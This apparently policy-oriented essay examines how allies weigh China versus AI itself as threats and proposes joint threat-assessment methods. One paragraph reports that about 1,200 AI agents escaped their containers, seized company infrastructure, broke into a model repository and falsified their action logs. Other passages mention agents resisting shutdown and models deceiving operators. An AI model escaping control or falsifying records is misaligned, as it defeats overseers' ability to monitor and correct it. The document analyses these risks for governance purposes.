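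Hours later Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the same assembly that governments should heed insiders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" and to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards". He said decisions about the technology were "too important to be left to chance", according to Mint's *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded*.

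The two leaders disagreed about the threat itself as well as the response. Burnham treated the existential danger as serious enough to plan for, while Trump called such fears a "hoax". But both men were concerned with more than one kind of threat. Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'* that Burnham also accused Russia and other states of using AI to spread disinformation, and that Britain was building an AI defence partnership with the United States. Trump acknowledged that every major technology "brings challenges" and had earlier said that the Justice Department could monitor AI if necessary.

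Other allies have also endorsed both concerns. Norway, Finland and Germany belonged to Pax Silica by late June, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). All three also supported the September appeal. Japan signed the San Francisco Declaration and, two years earlier, the Seoul ministers' warning about AI that evades human oversight. Japanese companies supply equipment and materials that chipmakers around the world need, so Japan has more to protect from theft and smuggling than most countries.

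The EU's position is harder to classify because it insists on its own laws whatever the threat. Before talks with Washington on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, an EU representative said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The EU could accept an American account of the danger from China and still refuse to let Washington decide how Europe regulates AI.

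Australia combined the two approaches within a week. It signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. On 18 November, ABC Color's *Albanese defiende una IA segura y cooperativa ante su potencial económico* (2026) reported that Albanese had told leaders in Shenzhen that no economy could seize all of AI's opportunities alone, and had reminded them of Australia's new safety requirements for the most advanced systems. On 21 November, Australia and China announced a dialogue on AI safety, governance and use. According to 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*, Albanese described the Australian standards as a way to shape AI's future instead of being shaped by it.

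Some American officials treat the two views as incompatible. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, told reporters on 1 December that the world was divided between people who see technology as a source of progress and people who see it as a threat. He said the United States was on the side of the "builders", SBS News reported. By that description, Burnham is among those who see technology as a threat, though his government had signed Helberg's declaration two weeks earlier.

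### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

While Trump was rejecting international oversight, his officials were talking to China about AI accidents. In September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, discussed an emergency mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of serious AI incidents. After Trump and Xi met in Washington that month, the US government announced a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

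VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the channel was still not working in mid-November and that the two sides relied on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November that the two sides would use the talks to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

What they agreed in Shenzhen is less clear. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, said the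 summit had produced only symbolic pledges on issues such as nuclear restraint.

These talks are weak evidence that Washington and Beijing share a fear of AI that Washington's allies do not. The emergency mechanism is meant to stop an AI incident or a misunderstanding from growing into a security crisis. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might mistake it for an NSA attack and retaliate. Australia's government was very unlikely to suspect Washington of attacking Medicare. Rivals need a hotline partly because they distrust each other, so a government can want one even if it thinks accidents are rare.

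UN Secretary-General António Guterres compared the situation to the Cold War, when rivals recognised that they had to manage shared dangers. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. Each still regarded the other as its main enemy, and the Americans kept planning with NATO for a Soviet attack.

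The United States, China and many American allies endorsed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from AI. That agreement was much stronger than the 2026 plans by the United States and China for regular talks, warnings and shared testing methods, which dealt with procedure rather than how dangerous AI is.

The United States and China probably had opposite reasons for refusing to support binding measures in September, so their shared refusal is not good evidence of a common view either. The White House was wary of rules that could cause American companies to lose ground to Asian rivals, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Xi had called in July for international cooperation and said that no single country should dominate AI. China had also just launched its own organisation for AI cooperation, which grew from 29 to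 37 members by November.

### How allies responded to the talks

Some American partners opened or maintained their own channels with Beijing. Australia began a new dialogue, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, promoted practical cooperation with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. These steps came days after both countries had signed the San Francisco Declaration. They weren't necessarily a reaction to Trump's meeting with Xi, as Australia's relations with China had been improving since 2022. Berliner Zeitung's *China und Australien* noted that the Australian agreement is limited because it does not commit the two countries to develop AI together.

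Burnham seemed comfortable with rivals talking. He cited Britain's work with China as one reason Britain could bring countries together on common standards. A government that fears accidents has good reason to welcome an American channel to Beijing, since that government would benefit from any warning that prevented a crisis.

But the channel also gives allies a reason for concern. It is for the United States and China, so Beijing could learn of a serious accident at an American company before Canberra or London did. The two powers could also decide what counts as an incident without consulting the smaller countries that would have to accept the definition. Washington could avoid both problems by warning its allies at the same time as Beijing and consulting them about the terms.

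### Does racing a rival make an accident more likely?

Companies and governments in a hurry have less time to test their systems, so a race could make accidents more likely. Slowing down could let the rival catch up. In this invented example, the country with the best AI has to choose a policy for the coming year:

| Policy | Chance of a serious AI accident | Chance that the rival takes the lead |
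|---|---|---|
| Race | 4% | 5% |
| Slow down alone | 2% | 15% |
| Slow down together with the rival | 2% | 5% |

If the country slows down alone, it cuts the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of losing the lead by 10. Slowing down alone is worth doing only if an accident would be more than five times as bad as losing the lead. Two allies can therefore accept every figure in the table and still disagree. An ally that thinks an accident would be twice as bad will want to race, and one that thinks it would be ten times as bad will want to slow down.

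Whether a country sees a rival or AI itself as the greater threat may depend on whether it leads in AI. Washington would lose its advantage if it fell behind China. A European government would probably also prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but after the events of June it cannot be sure of access to American models. The less it expects to benefit from the American lead, the less risk of an accident it will accept to preserve it.

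Both allies would choose the third policy over racing, because it reduces the danger of an accident without giving anything up. But it works only if the rival keeps its promise. If the rival secretly carried on, the allies would be in the second row without knowing it, so they would want a way to check. This is one reason it matters whether American and Chinese officials actually share testing methods, even if their first agreement is modest.

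Supporters of racing reasonably reply that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. With a lead of a year rather than a week, a country could stop for three months to test a worrying model without losing its lead. This argument depends on the leading country being willing to stop. Trump's promise to encourage AI and not rein it in makes that harder to count on, at least for allies who worry about accidents. The 2026 incidents do not settle the question, because a company in no hurry could also have failed to notice its agent on an Australian website.

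Some precautions help against both dangers. Protecting models from theft makes it harder for a rival to copy them and keeps anyone from running a stolen copy without safeguards. Monitoring AI agents closely makes a developer more likely to catch both a spy misusing them and an agent exceeding its instructions. Allies could require these measures without first deciding which danger is worse.

Other measures require governments to decide which threat worries them more. To learn whether a Chinese model might deceive its operators, Western experts may have to show Chinese experts how they test for deception. That could make Chinese systems safer, which is good for everyone if the main danger is an accident. But some tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, would also help China measure and improve its weapons. A government that mainly fears China would keep those tests secret, while one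 that mainly fears losing control of AI might share at least some of them.

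## How could allies produce a regular joint assessment?

Allies that disagree about whether China or AI itself is the greater danger could still jointly estimate both dangers and update their estimates as models improve. No allied body is known to do this regularly for advanced AI. Several proposals from 2024 to 2026 would supply parts of such a process. They all face the same difficulties: governments keep their best intelligence secret, models change within months, companies hold much of the evidence, and some governments may want a particular answer.

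### Zelikow's three circles

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the United States and its allies assess AI threats as a coalition. Philip Zelikow is a historian and former American diplomat, and one of his co-authors is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They wanted governments to evaluate both what hostile people and states could do with the most advanced models and what could happen if people lost control of a highly capable one. They took no position on how soon AI might match humans at nearly everything, so governments that disagree about that could still take part.

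Allied experts would have to do much more than test commercial products, because a hostile state might train a model on military or criminal data that no Western company has. They would sometimes have to build dangerous models themselves, to develop countermeasures and to learn what signs of such work their intelligence services should look for.

Few governments would share that kind of research widely, so the plan has three circles of cooperation:

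- A small circle would do the secret defence work. It would start with the American and British AI institutes and add other allies later. The Five Eyes countries would not join automatically, because their partnership grew out of collecting signals intelligence.
- A larger circle would include the countries that supply chips and other equipment, along with a wider community of AI institutes. China could join the suppliers if it set up an institute.
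- The largest circle would share scientific findings with the rest of the world, including China, through work such as the *International AI Safety Report*.

An ally outside the small circle would receive guidance and eventually technical standards, but not the most sensitive evidence behind them. Intelligence services partly address this problem by dividing reports with a "tear line". The secret details go above the line, and a version that more countries may read but often cannot check goes below it.

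Zelikow and colleagues also wrote that companies "should not grade their own homework". They accepted that government institutes lacked the resources to repeat every company's tests, but thought the institutes should at least be able to judge how good those tests were. They wanted to keep this work separate from regulation, which would remain a national responsibility.

The plan's main weakness is that it depends on Washington, which would be formally responsible for the authoritative evaluations. In September 2026, the White House temporarily asked companies to withhold new models from Britain's AISI. The United States and Britain, the two countries at the centre of the small circle, would need an access agreement that neither could suspend so easily on its own.

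### Building the models together

Allies could see much more of the evidence if they helped train the models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, partly based on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Members would pay for data centres together and train one generation of models at a time. They would have to tell each other when a training run would start, how long it would last, and how much computing power and which data it would use.

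This would weaken the companies' control over the evidence more than any of the other proposals, but it would do little for political independence. Belfield thought voting could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. He therefore expected the United States to make the decisions and only notify or consult the others, who could object or leave. They would have some leverage, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply essential parts of the chip industry. They could even threaten to start a project without the United States, but he doubted that East Asian countries would risk losing American protection.

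Security would be strict. Most of the computing would take place in the United States, and staff might have to accept intrusive vetting and work in windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield warned that secrecy can make an assessment worse. He partly blamed secrecy for the "bomber gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in bombers. An allied project would have more people who could question such an estimate, provided they had clearance to see it.

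Belfield compared the partnership with private and purely national projects and ranked it first on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. He was probably right about feasibility, since American companies were still training the leading models separately two years later.

### Pooling tests and incident reports

Other countries could start without the United States. In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argued that middle powers should share testing facilities and set up a common system for reporting AI incidents, according to a summary in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Their examples included India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU. To get evidence from companies, these countries would require tests before release and independent audits in exchange for access to their combined markets.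 They could prepare a joint position for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

Training rival models would be much harder. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). But a country doesn't need large data centres to collect incident reports. If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach to a common register within three days of discovering it, Australia and every other member would have known in August instead of September.

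Such a register would need a strict definition of an incident. According to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), documented incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The count is based on data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD collects its cases from news reports, so some of the increase may reflect more coverage of AI.

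Some people doubt that middle powers have enough influence. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, an adviser said at a private meeting in Ottawa in June that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development. The adviser concluded that Canada needed a coalition. But that same week the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Prime Minister Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead it.

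*Middle power AI agency*, from the think tank Brookings, recommends that middle powers cooperate but keep their aims modest. A joint register is modest enough to fit that advice. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht argues that these countries underestimate how fast AI is progressing. If he is right, an assessment they wrote alone might be independent of Washington but understate the urgency.

### A standards body for AI

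Oxford researcher Trager (2026) proposed an international standards body in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December. His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. The FATF examines whether governments regulate banks properly, rather than inspecting the banks itself, and puts countries that fail on a grey list or a blacklist. Banks often stop doing business with blacklisted countries because a mistake could cost them billions in fines.

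The AI body would work similarly. Its members would agree on standards, such as a ban on deploying models that pose severe biological risks, and write them into national law. The body would certify countries that met the standards, and members would trade AI technology only with those countries. The Netherlands, for example, could refuse to send its lithography machines to uncertified countries. To monitor compliance, the body could obtain data from companies that supply computing power, and leading developers could agree to share information with it directly.

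Trager thought members could set up the body within months. The FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration rather than a treaty, and it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

Others had already suggested the comparison. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists the FATF among possible models, and Shlomit Wagman argued in Fortune (2026) that finance is a better analogy than nuclear arms control because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure. Trager and several colleagues had previously proposed an International AI Organisation, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

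Trager's new proposal avoids one of two obstacles identified by Chatham House, a British think tank. China cannot accept agreements that give outsiders access to its confidential models, but the FATF's method does not require such access. The other obstacle, which remains, is that the United States has little reason to let an international agreement constrain its AI industry. Trager expected both countries to join if enough of their trading partners did.

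The FATF is a less encouraging model for political independence. Coda Story, a news site, points out that the FATF put the tiny island states of Niue and the Marshall Islands on its first blacklist but has often overlooked breaches by big countries that it would not have tolerated from small ones. The same bias would be a serious fault in an AI body, because the most capable models come from the United States and China.

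Company records may also be unreliable. According to Trager, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from their digital containers in the spring of 2026, took over part of the company's infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, the largest repository of AI models. They also found a way to falsify the records of their actions. Even an honest company could therefore unknowingly give a regulator false records, unless someone keeps a copy that the agents cannot reach.

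| Proposal | Secrecy | Speed | Evidence held by companies | Political independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikow's small circle | Can use secret evidence, but few allies see it | Fast, because the institutes already exist | Institutes check company tests | Weak if Washington controls access |
| Belfield's partnership | Very strict | Probably years | Members follow the training themselves | Washington decides |
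| Middle powers | Mostly public or commercial information | Quick for incident reports, slower for testing | Market access is the incentive to share | Free of Washington, but members have trade interests of their own |
| Trager's standards body | Public standards, confidential company data | Months, by his estimate | Developers and computing suppliers report data | Large countries may get easier treatment |

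Only Zelikow's plan is mainly about assessing threats. A country could meet all of Trager's standards and still be attacked by a neighbour's hackers. But the proposals are compatible, because the small circle could write an assessment using incident reports from the middle powers and company data collected by the body Trager proposes.

### How to make a joint estimate

Analysts first need a question they can answer. The UK government's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* says analysts should find out what decision their reader has to make. A health minister deciding on backup systems, for example, could use an answer to "Will an AI-assisted cyberattack interrupt hospital services in a member country for more than 24 hours by the end of 2028?", and everyone could later check that answer. An answer to "Is AI dangerous?" would not help the minister much.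 Loss of control would need a separate question, such as whether operators will fail to stop an AI agent within a day.

The time horizon matters as much as the wording. Britain has assessed malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. An incident with a 20 per cent chance of happening each year has a 36 per cent chance of happening at least once in two years (1 − 0.8²) and a 67 per cent chance in five (1 − 0.8⁵). American intelligence reports would call the first figure "unlikely" and the second "likely". If allies used the British periods, an AI accident could look more probable than an AI-assisted attack only because analysts had assessed it over a longer period.

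Each government would then contribute its evidence and state where it came from. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* requires British analysts to include contradictory information if it significantly affects a judgement, and to separate what they know from what they assume. For AI, it would also help to mark whether each finding came from a developer, a government test or intelligence. Some evidence would be too secret to share, but the government holding it could at least disclose that it existed and how much it had changed that government's estimate.

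Each government should make its first estimate before it sees the others'. Otherwise the first estimate shared, probably the American one, could influence the rest. Suppose that five allies put the chance of the hospital attack at 10, 15, 20, 60 and 65 per cent. The average is 34 per cent, which none of them believes, and the median is 20 per cent. Neither figure shows that two allies think an attack is more likely than not.

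The analysts would next compare their reasons. The two worried governments may have a secret report about a criminal group, or they may assume that hospitals will be slow to update their software. Some of the others may change their minds when they hear this, but they shouldn't have to. If the split remains, the final text should give both groups of figures and explain the difference. It should also name the government behind each figure, at least in the secret version, because that would make the figure harder for the government to disown. By contrast, no government was formally committed to the EU's threat analysis of 2020.

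The estimate should give the probability of a threat without recommending a response. Zelikow and colleagues thought that evaluators should inform elected governments about risks but let those governments weigh the risks against the benefits. Ministers could decide on a response after the estimate was final, so that nobody could adjust the probability to suit the budget.

Every estimate also needs an expiry date. At the pace AISI measured in February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete grows about 2.4-fold in half a year. An annual assessment would be badly out of date before its replacement arrived, so six months is probably the longest sensible interval. Certain events should trigger an earlier revision, and allies should agree on them in advance. They might include:

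- a model taking over a test network that defenders are actively protecting
- an openly available model matching the best restricted one at hacking
- an AI agent that continues to act after its operators try to stop it
- a government or company cutting off the testers' access

A list like this prevents a government from blocking a revision because the timing is awkward. Readers also learn more when there is no news, since they know what the analysts were watching for.

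### What "likely" means in British, American and NATO reports

Analysts often translate their numbers into words, and allied standards define the same words differently. The British ranges come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), the American ones from Intelligence Community Directive 203, and NATO's from its 2016 doctrine on intelligence procedures:

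| Standard | "Unlikely" | "Likely" | Next term above "likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | About 25–35% | About 55–75% | "Highly likely", about 80–90% |
| United States | 20–45% | 55–80% | "Very likely", 80–95% |
| NATO | 10–40% | 60–90% | "Highly likely", over 90% |

Suppose the allies agree on this sentence: "An AI-assisted attack is likely to interrupt hospital services in a member country by the end of 2028." A British analyst who puts the chance at 55 per cent and a NATO analyst who puts it at 90 per cent can both accept it. If an attack would cost 100 units and a measure that prevented it would cost 70, the expected loss is 55 on the British analyst's estimate, so the measure is too expensive, and 90 on the NATO analyst's, so it is worth buying.

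A reader who compares British, American and NATO papers might also see a disagreement that doesn't exist. If all the analysts agree on a probability of 85 per cent, the British will write "highly likely", the Americans "very likely" and NATO "likely". The three standards overlap on "likely" only from 60 to 75 per cent.

The simplest remedy is to print the numbers beside the words. Some analysts dislike numbers because they can look more precise than the evidence justifies, but a range such as "60 to 75 per cent" largely avoids this. The UK government also has a separate scale for confidence, or how solid the basis for a judgement is. An estimate of 50 per cent can come from a dozen good tests with mixed results or from almost no information, and a new test should change the second estimate much more than the first. The American directive bars analysts from combining likelihood and confidence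 in one sentence, because readers confuse them.

### Objections to joint estimates

A consensus assessment can hide dissent. After the invasion of Iraq, a US Senate committee found that American intelligence agencies had suffered from groupthink about Iraq's weapons. Groupthink could be worse in a joint assessment, since a small ally may not want to be the only one to disagree with the United States.

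Separate first estimates help because analysts have to write down their doubts before they know whether anyone shares them. The allies could also appoint a few people to argue against the draft. According to an introduction to Scott's *Beyond the Space Race*, the CIA created a unit called the Red Cell for a similar purpose after the September 11 attacks. The allies would also need to pass on any dissent they record. In the American estimate of October 2002, the State Department's analysts disputed the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A public version that month mentioned only that "some" specialists disagreed about the purpose of certain metal tubes. A summary for ministers or the public should therefore include any dissent that would change a decision and identify who holds it.

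The ally with the most evidence can also shape the result without pressuring anyone, because it chooses what to share and the others may then repeat its findings to each other. Suppose an ally thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real, then learns of a test result that is four times as likely if the danger is real than if it is not. Its estimate should rise to 50 per cent. If three agencies report that same test and the ally mistakes the reports for independent evidence, its estimate will rise to 94 per cent.

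Recording the origin of each finding would catch that mistake. Analysts could also calculate the estimate with and without the dominant ally's evidence, and publish both figures. If the estimate fell from 60 to 15 per cent without American evidence, ministers would know how much they were relying on it. That evidence could still be right. In the autumn of 2021, the allies with the most evidence were right about Russia's plans. Allies without a joint process depend on the same evidence, usually with less opportunity to question it.

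The newest objection is that intelligence services increasingly use AI to sort and summarise information, and two services' systems could give conflicting reports about the same danger. Each service's analysts might trust their own system, especially if neither system can explain how it reached its conclusion.

A conflict between two systems' reports can be useful if the analysts investigate it. They can give both systems the same documents and check which sources each one relied on. If the reports still differ, the analysts can compare how well the two systems did on earlier questions whose answers are now known. A conclusion that nobody can trace to a source should not count as evidence.

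Allies may find it harder to notice a mistake when their AI tools agree. If several allies use the same American model, it could leave the same fact out of all their reports, and they would see no discrepancy. At least one team should therefore answer each important question without AI, or with a model from a different developer. This matters most when the question is whether AI systems deceive their users.
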